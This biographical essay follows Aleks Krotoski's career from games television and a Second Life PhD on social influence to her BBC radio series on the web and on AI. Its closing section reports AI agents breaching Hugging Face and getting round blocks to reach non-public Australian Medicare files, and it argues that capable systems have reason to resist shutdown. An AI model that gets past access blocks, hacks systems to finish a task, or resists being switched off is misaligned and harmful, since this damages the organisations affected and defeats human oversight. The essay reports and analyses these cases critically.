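# Aleks Krotoski: social psychologist, technology journalist and BBC broadcaster

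## Games, journalism and a doctorate on influence online, 1999 to 2010

Aleks Krotoski is an American social psychologist, writer and broadcaster who has worked mostly in Britain. She presents *The Artificial Human*, a BBC Radio 4 series on AI, and teaches at New York University's Tisch School of the Arts. On the front page of her website, *Social Psychologist, Broadcaster, Researcher*, she dates her reporting on technology and society from 1999, the year she began presenting a programme about computer games on British television.

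### From Oberlin to late-night television

Krotoski studied psychology at Oberlin College in Ohio and took her BA in 1996. She was drawn to social psychology, the study of how other people affect what a person thinks, feels and does. In *One on one with Aleks Krotoski* (2014), a questionnaire in the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, she named her first teacher of the subject, Steve Mayer, as the person who had inspired her. The web reached Oberlin while she was there. In the University of Surrey interview *From Surrey student to BBC broadcaster and author*, she remembered waiting an hour for a picture of the singer Jarvis Cocker to load on his band's website.

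After college Krotoski moved to Britain and began working in television. From 1999 to 2001 she presented *Bits*, a late-night Channel 4 show about video games, with Emily Booth and Emily Newton Dunn. In 2001 and 2002 she presented *Thumb Bandits*, a games review programme, with Iain Lee.

Massively multiplayer online role-playing games took Krotoski back to psychology. In these games, thousands of people enter the same setting over the internet, each controlling a character. Unlike the programmed characters a player met alone on a console, the other characters were people, who could bargain, make friends, show off and lie, and who could look like almost anything they chose. Krotoski told the University of Surrey that she grew interested in how players presented themselves and influenced one another. She began talking to researchers in the field and became interested in those who worked on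 identity.

She has also told a less flattering story about why she started a PhD. While filming for Channel 4, she had to walk down a street doing her nails and talking to the camera, and she thought, "Is this what I got a psychology degree for?" By her account in The Psychologist, she decided on the spot to quit television and study for a PhD. This is broadly consistent with the story about games drawing her to the doctorate, since it mainly explains why she left television.

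### Surrey and the Guardian

Krotoski says the University of Surrey was one of only two universities in Britain that then offered both a master's degree and a doctorate in social psychology. She arrived after six years out of education and finished the master's in 2004, with a project on online games and the offline selves of their players.

She kept working as a journalist throughout. In 2003 she became a core contributor to the Guardian's games blog. A few years later she started on *Tech Weekly*, the newspaper's technology podcast, and by then she was covering technology in general, not only games. *Aleks Krotoski*, a short biography on the Live Forever Club's longevity site, dates her time on the podcast to 2007–2015.

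She also did paid research. In 2004 she wrote *Chicks and Joysticks*, a report on women and gaming, for the trade association of Britain's games publishers. Two years later she contributed to a report on games in the school curriculum by the same association and the education ministry. The publishers had an obvious interest in both subjects, which is worth remembering when reading the reports.

Krotoski made computer games for a while, and people who wanted to enter the industry would ask her whether to take one of the new degrees in games design. She advised them to study religion, literature, world history or psychology instead, because everyone else would have the same design training and they would bring something different.

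### The thesis on Second Life

For her doctorate she chose Second Life, a virtual world where people meet and act online through figures they control, called avatars. Linden Lab, which Philip Rosedale formed in 1999, opened it to the public in June 2003. The Association for Psychological Science's *Get a (Second) Life* describes avatars buying houses, forming relationships, flying and teleporting. Second Life has no points, levels or way to win. Its residents mostly talk, build things, trade them and go to events, so it suits a researcher who wants to observe how people interact when they aren't competing.

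In *Social Influence in Second Life*, Krotoski (2010) studied, in the words of the subtitle, "social network and social psychological processes in the diffusion of belief and behaviour".

Social influence is a change in a person's beliefs or behaviour caused by other people. The best-known demonstration is Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people said which of three lines matched another in length after other members of the group had answered. The correct answer was obvious, but participants often went along with the group even when it was wrong. Rayburn-Reeves, Wu and colleagues at the University of Kentucky set out to repeat the experiment in Second Life. Some participants judged the lines alone, and others judged them with three avatars whose answers the experimenters had fixed beforehand. If the second group made more mistakes, the avatars would probably be the cause.

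An experiment like this measures influence at one moment in one small group. It also doesn't show whether the participants came to believe the wrong answer or merely gave it, which is one reason to distinguish belief from behaviour, as the subtitle does. To study how a belief or habit spreads through thousands of people, a researcher needs a map of who knows whom. This map is a social network in the technical sense, with each person shown as a point and each tie between two people as a line.

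An invented example shows how such a map works and why a psychologist would want more than the map. Among five residents, Ada, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another, Cleo is also friends with Dev, and Dev is friends with Ella. Ada starts greeting people with a new dance, and each of the others copies it once at least half of their friends are doing it. Ben joins first because one of his two friends is dancing. Cleo has three friends, so Ada alone isn't enough, but Cleo joins once Ben does. Dev follows Cleo, Ella follows Dev, and after four rounds all five are dancing. Every path from Ada to Dev runs through Cleo, so if Cleo hates dancing, the dance never gets past Ben.

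If Dev trusts Ella three times as much as Cleo and weighs their examples accordingly, Cleo's dancing counts for a quarter of what Dev sees among friends. Dev needs half, so the dance stops at three people instead of five. Every friendship is the same as before, so a forecast based on the map alone would have been wrong.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Aleks Krotoski*, a profile from her later years as a research associate there, describes a thesis about how attitudes cluster and behaviours spread through online communities. It focused on how people experience social identity, trust and credibility. Social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to groups. Social identity and credibility are harder to judge in Second Life than face to face, because residents meet under invented names and in bodies they have designed, but they still had to decide whom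 to believe.

A single snapshot of a network can't show why opinions cluster among friends in a virtual world, which is a problem for any study of this sort. The friends may have persuaded one another, become friends because they already agreed, or all heard the same talk at the same event. It helps to know the order of events and to ask people why they changed their minds.

The University of Michigan's *Second Life data offers window into how trends spread* reports that researchers there, including Eytan Bakshy, obtained records from Linden Lab covering 130 days in late 2008 and early 2009. The records let them trace the order in which 100,229 users took up 106,499 gestures, the small animations that let an avatar wave or dance. According to *Adoption of content in SecondLife*, the university's summary for the IGERT research training programme, users took up a gesture faster when more of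 their friends had done so, though each additional friend had less effect than the one before. Gestures that spread from friend to friend also tended to be niche items that never became widely popular.

Those results count against the rule that Ada's friends followed. Under that rule, the first friend to dance may have no effect and the second may be decisive. For free gestures, the first friend seems to matter most. People may need only one example to adopt a habit that costs nothing, but several to adopt a belief that could embarrass them. The gesture records cannot settle this, because they show who adopted which gesture and when, but not whom they trusted.

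Krotoski's methods could examine that question more deeply, but they took much more work. The Oxford profile lists participant observation in virtual worlds, where the researcher takes part in the life being studied, and live interviews conducted by computer. It also lists data scraping, the use of a program to copy large amounts of information from a site. The scraping seems to have given her the most trouble. In *Research intelligence*, a profile for Times Higher Education, Fearn (2010) quotes her as saying that she spent a whole year of the PhD trying to work out how to process what she had captured. She was "over the moon" about it as a social psychologist but "terrified" as a researcher.

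The terror is understandable, because a group of 100 people has 4,950 possible friendships, all of which a student can check with a questionnaire, while a group of 10,000 has nearly 50 million. Krotoski had also come from an American college, and told Fearn it was "a bit of a shock" that British universities expected PhD students to arrive with solid research skills.

By the end of 2008, Krotoski had a related chapter awaiting publication. Written with Evanthia Lyons and Julie Barnett, it analysed the social networks of Second Life for a collection on virtual worlds edited by Don Heider. She later presented her findings to general readers in *Untangling the Web* (2013), which she told The Psychologist was where she published the results of her academic work of the 2000s. In her interviews with Fearn and with her old university, she talked about how new the subject was and how much data it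 produced, but gave no figures for her findings.

Krotoski filmed *The Virtual Revolution*, a television series about the web that the BBC had asked her to present, between handing in her thesis and defending it at her viva, the oral examination. She travelled around the world for the series and, she says, questioned pretty much everybody she had cited, an opportunity few doctoral students get. She came back able to state with confidence that "all my interpretations of the internet were correct". She may be half joking. In any case, the people whom a thesis cites in support are among the most likely to agree with it, so their agreement is weak evidence that she was right.

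Sources disagree on the year of the doctorate. Fearn and the Oxford Internet Institute both give 2009, while Surrey's repository gives 14 September 2010 as the date of submission. The later date is hard to reconcile with Krotoski having submitted the thesis before filming *The Virtual Revolution*, which BBC Two broadcast in February 2010. Fearn was also already writing about "Dr Krotoski" that July. The most likely explanation is that a final copy reached the repository in September 2010, but this is a guess.

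### Ethics without a rulebook

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who sign a form and know when the experiment starts, people in a virtual world can be studied without their knowledge or consent. A researcher can stand in a crowd as another avatar or copy residents' friends lists. Hiding legal names does not solve the problem, because a resident may have spent years building a reputation under an invented name, and exposing that name can do harm.

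When Krotoski began her doctorate, some of Surrey's sociologists were studying life online, but by her account nobody in psychology was. There was no ethics review board for online work either. She told the University of Surrey that she insisted on taking her PhD through ethics review anyway. Presumably the ordinary board reviewed it, under rules that did not foresee this kind of study. She said it was thrilling to feel that she and her colleagues were writing the benchmark guidelines, and she went on to write such guidelines for the British Psychological Society.

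Protecting people's privacy limits what this kind of research can explain. Linden Lab removed all identifying information before the Michigan team got its records, which protected the residents but meant that the team could not ask any of them why they had copied a friend. Researchers who want to ask people about trust have to know who those people are, and so take on duties of consent and confidentiality that they would not have with anonymous records of gestures. Krotoski later worked on the ethics of new technologies with the Oxford Internet Institute, the British Library and the Web Science Trust, whose concern extended to engineers and the general public as well as researchers. She answered "Ethics committees" when The Psychologist asked her in 2014 for one great thing that psychology had achieved.

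### Back towards the university

After finishing her PhD and a television series, Krotoski said she wanted to be an academic. In June 2010 she became researcher-in-residence at the British Library for *Growing Knowledge*, a nine-month exhibition of technologies that might change how scholars work. Visitors could try prototypes, and CIBER, a research group at University College London, was to help evaluate how researchers and students responded. Krotoski's role was to gather and assess the findings and to interview researchers about the technology they used. She said the aim was to find out what the library could offer by looking at what researchers were doing, not just to guess at the future. She was also passionate about how the exhibition could change researchers' relationship with the people they study, and said her own use of new technologies in research inspired her approach to the role.

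She told Fearn that she was already talking to several universities about posts. "I didn't do a PhD to become a TV presenter again," she said. That October she joined the Oxford Internet Institute as a research associate, and she remained affiliated with it until November 2019. Still, she never quite chose between academia and journalism. Asked for one regret in 2014, she said she wished she would stop dithering between the two.

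## The web on television, in print and on radio, 2010 to 2023

Between 2010 and 2023, Krotoski repeatedly asked, on television, in a book and on the radio, whether the web changes people or whether they behave much as before with new tools. She examined the case for change at length in *The Virtual Revolution*, the series she had filmed between her thesis and her viva. By 2013 she had firmly concluded that the web had not changed people much.

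### *The Virtual Revolution*

BBC Two showed the series in four hour-long episodes between 30 January and 20 February 2010. The BBC made it with the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, to look back on the web's first twenty years.

The makers announced the series in July 2009, under the working title *Digital Revolution*, and asked the public to comment on their ideas on a blog. They then released unedited footage under a licence that let other people reuse it. Russell Barnes, the series producer, said the team did not want to observe bloggers "from on high". The final title also came from a public appeal, which Stephen Fry, one of the interviewees, joined.

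This openness seems to have won the series its two main prizes. Krotoski (2013) calls it "Emmy- and Bafta-winning" in the author note to *Untangling the Web*, which is true, though the award categories were narrower than that suggests. The BBC and the Open University won an International Digital Emmy for "Digital Program: Non-Fiction" in Cannes in April 2010. The International Academy of Television Arts & Sciences' *New Zealand Wins First International Emmy(R) Award* (2010) describes how users could debate ideas, suggest content and re-edit footage, but barely mentions what the programmes argued. BAFTA's *TV Awards Winners Announced* (2010) lists the series under New Media and calls it a "collaborative documentary experiment".

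In the opening episode, "The Great Levelling?", Krotoski examined the hope that the web would put people on an equal footing. She traced it to the WELL, an early online community with roots in 1960s counterculture, and interviewed its founder, Stewart Brand. Wikipedia was her main example of the hope coming true. She also met Ory Okolloh, who founded Ushahidi, a service Kenyans used to speak out after the unrest that followed their 2007 election. But companies had learned to make money from the web, and volunteers had built their own hierarchies. She questioned Jimmy Wales about Wikipedia's.

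The next programme, "Enemy of the State?", was about governments and their citizens. After the Iranian election of 2009, protesters used Twitter to get news out of the country, and Krotoski spoke to Austin Heap, who was developing software called Haystack to get around Iran's censors. The Iranian case is good evidence that the web makes it harder to keep a protest secret, but much weaker evidence that it helps people remove a government.

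"The Cost of Free" examined how web companies make money from what they know about their users. According to the Open University's summary, Google offers search, maps and video without charge and funds them through advertising based on what people look for, while Amazon recommends products based on customers' earlier choices. Both work better the more a company knows, so companies build databases of people's habits, and users give up some of their privacy. Krotoski put this to people who had grown rich from it, including Eric Schmidt of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and to critics such as the writer Andrew Keen.

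In "Homo Interneticus?" she asked whether the web was changing minds and friendships. The Open University describes a test at University College London of how the web might distract and overload the brain. She also went to South Korea, which the programme presented as the most wired country on Earth, with about 210,000 young people addicted to the internet.

Day (2010), in *Daytime TV*, a review for Times Higher Education, was not convinced. South Korea also did very well in international education rankings, and Day complained that Krotoski never asked whether other things, such as teacher-led lessons or respect for elders, mattered more than the internet. This is a fair objection to any argument about the internet's effects, good or bad, that relies on one country. Day also describes Krotoski nodding hard as the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield explained that computers appeal to the senses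 and not the intellect, a claim Krotoski would not have accepted so readily three years later. Krotoski herself suggested that the engineer Vannevar Bush had been right to predict, in 1945, that computers would make thinking more associative and less linear.

About 1.2 million people watched the first episode of *The Virtual Revolution*, and critics mostly liked it, with reservations. An arts website's review, "The Virtual Revolution, BBC Two" (2010), called it lucid and thought-provoking. Tom Sutcliffe of the Independent thought the series both premature and overdue, since nobody in the middle of a forest fire can know how it will burn out. Andrew Billen of the Times gave the episode three stars out of five and found its conclusion, that the web constantly reinvents itself, bland. Tim Dowling of the Guardian found Krotoski "convincingly authoritative" but tired of the phrase "empowering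 tool". Two other reviewers complained that the camera hardly left her.

### The argument of *Untangling the Web*

The series made Krotoski well known enough to get a column in the Observer. She and her editor listed 26 or 28 things people said the internet was doing, such as causing cancer, destroying family life and starting revolutions, and she set out to check these claims against research. Her book *Untangling the Web* (2013) grew out of a year of these columns. It has four parts, on the self, family and friends, society, and the future.

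Krotoski explained her method to an audience in Melbourne a month before publication. *Aleks Krotoski takes an expert look at the online world* (Krotoski and Hiskens, 2013) describes it as a line running from A to Z with the internet in the middle. She took some part of human life, such as friendship or mourning, and compared research from before and after the web to see whether people's motives and behaviour had changed. "The spoiler is that no, not really," she said. She found that people had mostly moved old habits online, and that "only a couple of areas", which she did not name in that conversation, seemed to be in flux.

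Krotoski answered complaints that Twitter is full of other people's breakfasts by citing Danica Radovanović, a researcher at Oxford. Radovanović classes such updates as phatic communication, meaning talk whose purpose is contact rather than information, like saying "how are you?" to a passing neighbour. Anthropologists had described this kind of talk decades before the web.

Krotoski was arguing against technological determinism, the view that technology, more than the people using it, decides how a society changes. This made the book's subtitle, *What the Internet is Doing to You*, rather awkward. She told Bick, in an interview in *Technology Can't Fight Back*, that such subtitles are there to sell copies. She said the telephone, water and electricity had changed people's behaviour "in some ways" but hadn't changed them fundamentally as human beings.

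Her claim depends a lot on what "fundamentally" means. Most people who worry about the web worry about behaviour, such as how much teenagers sleep, whether adults can finish a book and whom voters believe. If changes like these don't count as fundamental, her claim is fairly easy to defend, but it no longer answers the people she was arguing with.

### Hate and pornography

Krotoski wrote her chapters on sex, hate and death over one weekend in a borrowed cottage in a Scottish village, and came back "sort of shellshocked". She thought the chapter on hate was the most psychological of the three.

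It deals with two popular beliefs. The first is that people turn nasty online because they are anonymous. Krotoski cited psychological research on anonymity, from Philip Zimbardo's work in the 1960s to recent studies, and concluded that anonymity alone doesn't produce hate. Whether an anonymous person sends a stranger a threat or gives them money depends largely on the setting. She also admitted in the book that she had done some trolling herself.

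The other belief is that extremist websites turn ordinary visitors into terrorists. She relied on research for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which she dated to 2012. She said it found that such sites were poor at recruiting anyone who was not already vulnerable. In everything she had read, radicalisation also involved some face-to-face contact. Would-be terrorists who gathered online often spent their time arguing over who was the most righteous, much like members of other online groups.

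She argued similarly about pornography. She accepted evidence that people whose use is already a problem may look for increasingly extreme material, but denied that looking at pornography is enough to start anyone doing so, and found the idea offensive to the human race. That July the prime minister, David Cameron, announced plans for filters that households would have to opt out of. She called them impossible and a form of censorship, and thought politicians were picking on technology because it "can't fight back".

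In both cases, Krotoski accepted that online material might affect a vulnerable minority. She also admitted that psychologists did not know what made a person vulnerable, online or off. Without knowing that, nobody can say how many vulnerable people there are or be sure that time online does not make more people vulnerable.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The comparison works well against claims that the web has created a new kind of behaviour, since people were already making small talk, forming cliques and confiding in strangers. In an interview for Five Books, a site where experts recommend books, Krotoski mentioned research from the 1960s on how people tell a stranger on a train things they would never tell a close friend. Someone who knew that research could have predicted a good deal about online forums.

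It works much less well for showing that the web has no effect, because a habit can become far more common while its purpose stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million turned to political violence each year before the web, and that two in a million do now. In a country of 60 million, the rise from 60 people a year to 120 would be a disaster. Yet a psychologist comparing how people joined groups before and after the web would find the same motives and rituals, and might well report that nothing had changed.

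The web may also affect people in opposite ways that cancel out in an average. A lonely teenager may find friends online while a sociable one stops going out, leaving their average sociability unchanged. The comparison also can't easily separate the web's effects from those of everything else that changed between the 1980s and 2013. Day made the same objection about South Korea.

In *Untangling the Web*, Krotoski dismissed fears for the brain on the ground that "Twenty years isn't nearly enough time to reverse millennia of evolution." The Financial Times reviewer, who otherwise admired the book, replied that this sidesteps research on neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change within one lifetime. The reviewer is right, because evolution explains why babies are still born with much the same brains, but Nicholas Carr, the writer Krotoski was answering, was worried about what happens to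 those brains afterwards. In *Untangling Untangling the Web by Aleks Krotoski*, Blackman objected to her account of Carr's argument. Krotoski had him saying that people use their minds less than ever, but Blackman remembered his book, *The Shallows*, as saying that they use them differently, with more quick searching and less deep reading. Blackman also thought Krotoski argued too often with tabloid headlines and too rarely with intelligent critics.

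Krotoski did expect one slow effect. She told Bick that she could have several identities partly because she had lived for years before the web recorded anything. People whose lives are online from birth to death will not have that freedom, and she thought society would then "really have to think about this". As a remedy, she suggested that people learn to treat a foolish post from fifteen years ago as fifteen years old. She was doubtful about a right to have one's data deleted, because a gap in someone's history makes others suspect the worst. Her advice may be good, but it concerns a change the web is still making to people's lives, which no comparison made in 2013 could have measured.

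Her wider claim, "The internet is actually not doing anything to us," is therefore stronger than her evidence. It also seems at odds with some of the book's own material. According to Blackman, she describes online groups that make anorexia worse by swapping tips on how to hide weight loss from doctors. The London School of Economics (LSE) published an account of one of her talks that described the web as able to encourage isolation and prompt extremism. Krotoski's answer was that people do these things to one another, and the internet is only how they communicate. That is a reasonable view of who is to blame, but it is incomplete as an account of causes, because many members of such a group would never have met without the web.

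Most reviewers were less bothered. Boing Boing's *Untangling the Web* (2013) called the book calm and measured, and found its case that the internet was, on balance, a force for good convincing. Mind Hacks' *A detangler for the net* (2013) praised it as one of the best guides to how people relate online. The Mind Hacks reviewer, a King's College London researcher whom the book cites but places at the wrong college, also caught a mistake about psychiatry. Krotoski suggested that DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time, recognised internet addiction, but the closest condition appeared only in the appendix of the next edition. Nature gave the book a short notice, and John Naughton reviewed it for the Observer alongside Ethan Zuckerman's *Rewire*.

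### The people who design the web

In her last chapter Krotoski argued that no technology is neutral. She thought this was consistent with her earlier chapters, though it may look like a retreat from them. Someone at Google has to decide what makes a search result relevant, and someone at Facebook has to decide what counts as a friendship. If those decisions affect users, people are still affecting people, through software. Blackman quotes her warning that such companies "confirm our biases by telling us things that we already want to hear".

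The chapter came out of her research as a visiting fellow at LSE. In The Psychologist's *Big Picture* (2012), she said she was investigating how designers fit the "messy" human being into binary systems, and what they choose to leave out. One result was the Serendipity Engine, which she built after a passing remark by Eric Schmidt. The contraption explored what information a machine would need about people to offer them something they would find valuable. Her list included where they were, how they felt, what they believed and whether they had voted for the winning side. She also told Bick about a social psychologist who had spent the first nine months of an eighteen-month project persuading computer scientists that identity is fluid.

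During her doctorate, Krotoski was excited by how much she could learn about the residents of Second Life from its records, until she learned from her supervisors and her reading how little those records captured. By 2013 she thought people believed data too readily. She was astonished that so few were angry about that summer's revelations of American mass surveillance.

Google and the Nominet Trust funded the fellowship that supported this work, and Krotoski named both when she talked about it. Around the time the book came out, she was also the "New Media Sector Champion" for UKTI, the government department that promoted British business abroad. She has had a production company, Pillowfort Productions, since 2015, and has done commissioned work for clients including Google and the UK government.

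Readers should know this about a journalist who reports on technology companies and the governments that regulate them. There is some evidence that it didn't stop her from criticising either. The Serendipity Engine, which Google funded, was a critique of Google's assumptions, and she attacked Cameron's filters while she held the UKTI role. Still, funding can affect which questions a person asks as well as how they answer them, and outsiders seldom see that.

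### *The Digital Human*

By the time the book came out, Krotoski was also presenting *The Digital Human* on BBC Radio 4. The series began in 2012, though some accounts say 2011. A Mind Hacks post of 11 May 2012, *A look inside digital humanity*, reported that it had just started and that two episodes were online. In August 2012 The Psychologist reported that a second series was expected that October. Krotoski's page about the programme also gives 2012 as the start date and puts the total at almost two hundred episodes, made with a BBC team in Scotland.

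Episodes usually had short titles, often a single word, and started from something people had done or felt long before computers. "Capture", for instance, was about recording one's life. Krotoski looked at how sites such as Flickr and YouTube were affecting memory, and at how earlier attempts to record events had reflected who held power. The episodes took the same approach as *Untangling the Web* but had more room for stories.

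In "Detox", about distraction, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov said that to get any work done he locked his internet cable and phone in a safe with a timer, then locked up his screwdrivers so that he couldn't take the safe apart. Krotoski herself used a gentler method, a program called SelfControl that blocked chosen websites for a set time. When she told the story in Melbourne, she added the writer Douglas Rushkoff's remark that people who stand up to their BlackBerry are really standing up to their boss. She had set up an automatic reply saying that she read email twice a day, and some correspondents wrote back relieved, because a quick answer from her late in the day might have kept them at work. As her theory would predict, the pressure had come from what people expected of one another.

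Machines that imitate people are a harder test for the theory. In "Subservience" she asked whether the way people treat obedient robots affects the way they treat one another. Before-and-after research helps little here, because nobody had a talking servant without feelings before. People might get used to barking orders at robots and start doing the same to waiters, or they might keep the two apart as easily as most players of violent games separate play from real life. If the habit does carry over, it is hard to say that people are only doing things to one another, because one of the speakers is a machine.

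Some later episodes seem to give technology a larger role than she did in 2013. "Five Minutes" was about how "the mechanics of the digital environment" let misinformation overwhelm online platforms, and "Flip" was about how the internet had strayed from its original purpose of sharing knowledge. These descriptions come from the production team's episode notes, which are better evidence of the question each episode addressed than of Krotoski's own opinion. She had already said that designers build their values into what they make, so the change may be one of emphasis, after a decade in which designers' choices had become much easier to see.

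*The Digital Human*, on BBC Radio 4, won a Royal Society radio prize and a silver award from the Radio Academy. Its last regular episode, "Reminiscence", was broadcast on 13 November 2023 and covered technology and dementia. One contributor, Thomas Nørmark, described a grandmother who asked about her husband every morning and was upset each time to learn that he had died. On 19 February 2024 the team announced on the programme that the series was pausing so that they could concentrate on AI in a new programme with Kevin Fong as co-host.

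## The Artificial Human and her views on AI, 2024 to 2026

BBC Radio 4's *The Artificial Human* replaced *The Digital Human*. Krotoski presents it with Kevin Fong, who previously presented *13 Minutes to the Moon* on the BBC World Service. The first episode, broadcast on 19 February 2024, was about whether parents should let their children use AI for homework. By early November 2026 Radio 4 had released 55 episodes, most just under half an hour long.

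Each programme starts from a question, often one from a listener. The publicity promises to "'solve' AI", or at least to answer people's questions about it, because it "feels impenetrable and mysterious". That aim fits Krotoski's remark to the University of Surrey that people give up their agency, or capacity to choose and act, to the internet when they think of it as magical. If she is right, half an hour of clear explanation should restore a little of that agency.

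### From homework to machines that "think"

Many episodes are practical. One in March 2024 was about scammers who use voice cloning to sound like a bank manager or a child in distress. An episode that October began with a BBC Radio 4 listener called Chris, who finds other people's emotions hard to read and wanted to know whether AI could translate them.

Gordon, another listener, feared that AI would run out of human writing to learn from. His question led to "Will AI Eat Itself?" (January 2025), an episode about model collapse. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns to predict which words are likely to come next by training on vast amounts of text. Its own writing favours common patterns, so each model trained on the previous one's writing has fewer rare patterns to learn from. According to the episode notes on the podcast directory CastFox, the data scientist Julia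 Kempe told the presenters that training on such material also puts a "brick wall" in the way of better performance. Shayne Longpre of the Data Provenance Initiative suggested having people sort the good data from the bad. Models have improved a great deal since then, so developers can evidently avoid this problem.

"What Do I Do if AI Gets Me Wrong?" (June 2025) took up a more serious case. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. He asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to correct this and learned how hard that is. A language model composes each answer afresh from patterns spread across the whole system. Engineers therefore can't find and remove one false sentence the way a registry can delete an entry. The man took legal action. In 2013 Krotoski had doubted the value of a right to have one's data deleted.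 The Norwegian's case was much stronger than that of someone embarrassed by an old post, but he was less likely to get what he asked for.

Some of the most psychological episodes are about attachment to chatbots. "Why am I sad when my AI goes away?" (October 2025) followed OpenAI's decision to replace its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. Some users suddenly lost a persona they had shaped through long use and careful prompting. According to CastFox, their reactions ranged from irritation to distress. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder discussed whether OpenAI should have handled the change differently. Alan Cowen, whose company Hume AI has a commercial interest in the matter, talked about how to build personable AI responsibly.

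Krotoski's 2013 view that online harm is something people do to one another needs some adjustment here, because these friendships were with an AI model. People did still cause the loss, since staff at OpenAI decided when to retire the old model.

An episode on AI therapy the previous June also featured a machine standing in for a person. Ryan Broderick had turned to a chatbot during a period of poor mental health and was now seeing a human therapist, so he could compare the two. Zoha Khawaja, who studies how people use AI for support, explained the "therapeutic misconceptions" users are prone to. Broderick's comparison is useful, but one articulate guest can't show how often chatbots help or harm people.

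In June 2024 a listener called Martha asked The Artificial Human why the people who build AI systems project human qualities onto them. The presenters titled the episode "Can we stop saying AI can think". They took a more technical approach to the subject in February 2026, in "Are Large Language Models a Dead End?" Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, explained why he regards such models as a hack, and Jeff Hawkins described his Thousand Brains project, which he hopes will produce AI that understands the world more as people do.

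That October, BBC Radio 4 broadcast "Can AI be my new lab partner?", which covered laboratories where AI runs experiments round the clock and the question of who should own the discoveries. Wooldridge and Hawkins could still be right about understanding, because a system can produce valuable results without understanding the world as a person does, but "dead end" is a poor description of a technology advancing this fast.

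### Money and power

The format has a weakness when a question is about everyone at once, because an answer that is true for the listener who asked may be false for listeners as a whole. "Can AI get me a new job?", the title of a July 2024 episode, is one such question. One applicant with a well-polished letter may gain an advantage, but if every applicant uses the same tool, nobody gains one, and employers have more good letters to read.

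Krotoski and Fong have dealt with this partly by making programmes about the industry. In January 2026 they released three episodes on whether investors had created an AI bubble. CastFox lists Nathanael Benjamin of the Bank of England, who explained why the Bank had warned about inflated valuations, and the economist Diane Coyle, who considered how far the damage from a crash might spread. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long predicted such a crash, appeared in the third episode. A guest in the first thought the technology would probably be useful but the sales pitch didn't match reality. This distinction is sensible, because investors can pay far too much for shares in something that works, as many did with the web in the late 1990s.

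"Is AI killing Search?" (February 2026) was about who pays when a chatbot answers a question so well that the reader never visits the site the answer came from. Sajeeda Merali, head of a publishers' trade association, said that some larger publishers reported effects on up to half of the traffic concerned. The other guest was Jimmy Wales, whom Krotoski had questioned in 2010 about the hierarchies among Wikipedia's volunteers. In this episode, he discussed how AI companies rely on the volunteers' work and how seldom they credit them for it.

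Professional critics seem to have written little about BBC Radio 4's *The Artificial Human*. Krotoski's own page on the series quotes one line from the Guardian, whose writer found it refreshing to hear that AI cannot replace human contact. An anonymous listener complained that the series ignored AI's environmental impact, which is not quite fair, because the June 2024 episode "How green is my AI?" dealt with energy. According to the episode notes, a search through an AI like ChatGPT uses up to 40 times as much energy as a conventional one. This only partly answers the complaint, because the figure is a worst case and doesn't show total energy use. Forty times a very small amount may still be small unless hundreds of millions of people search this way every day.

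### Catastrophic risk in January 2025 and October 2026

The series has changed most in how it handles the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. It devoted a programme to the subject in January 2025, "Should AI have a 'kill switch'?", after a listener called Paul asked whether a clever enough AI would realise that it was a threat to society and switch itself off. The programme was mainly about where such fears come from. Krotoski and Fong asked Kanta Dihal, who researches the stories people tell about technology, why those stories had become more apocalyptic. Michael Rovatsos then explained the problems that AI was already causing and what people were doing about them. The notes on CastFox also suggest that talk of far-off futures may distract people from present problems, and may even be meant to.

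People were making films about pandemics long before 2020, so the history of a fear doesn't settle whether it is right. Paul's question also has an answer that doesn't depend on films. A system will usually achieve less of its goal once someone has switched it off, so greater intelligence gives it a reason to stay on, whatever the goal. It would shut itself down for society's sake only if its designers had succeeded in making society's welfare part of that goal.

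In *Are we losing control of AI?*, broadcast on 1 October 2026, Krotoski and Fong discussed two real incidents. One was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which detected it in July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Within a week OpenAI said that one of its models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told the presenters what it was like to be the target.

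The other incident came to light on 23 September, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that in June, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, the company's models kept running into blocks while looking up figures about Australia. Albanese said the agent found a way round them. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

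In its notes, BBC Radio 4 describes the Australian incident as the first time an autonomous AI "deliberately breached a government system", and places it months after the attack on Hugging Face. The order seems wrong, because the incident happened in June and only the announcement came later. The word "deliberately" is also doubtful. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site's code and found that it sent anyone who used the statistics service to a guest entrance with no password. The agent may simply have gone where the site directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, which could settle whether it acted deliberately.

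The evidence of hacking is better in another case. Martin also reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked agents from the same groups to genuine attack techniques against other websites in May and June, while the agents were doing routine data-collection tasks. This bears on Paul's question and on the doubt in January 2025 about why an AI would want to harm people, because an agent can do damage without hostility if breaking in is the quickest way to finish its task.

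*Will AI really kill us all?* followed on 21 October. According to the notes, public fear had returned because a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had gone public with his concerns. He isn't named, but he is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that Coxon had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought neither was acting responsibly. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he hadn't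 said what anyone should do about the danger.

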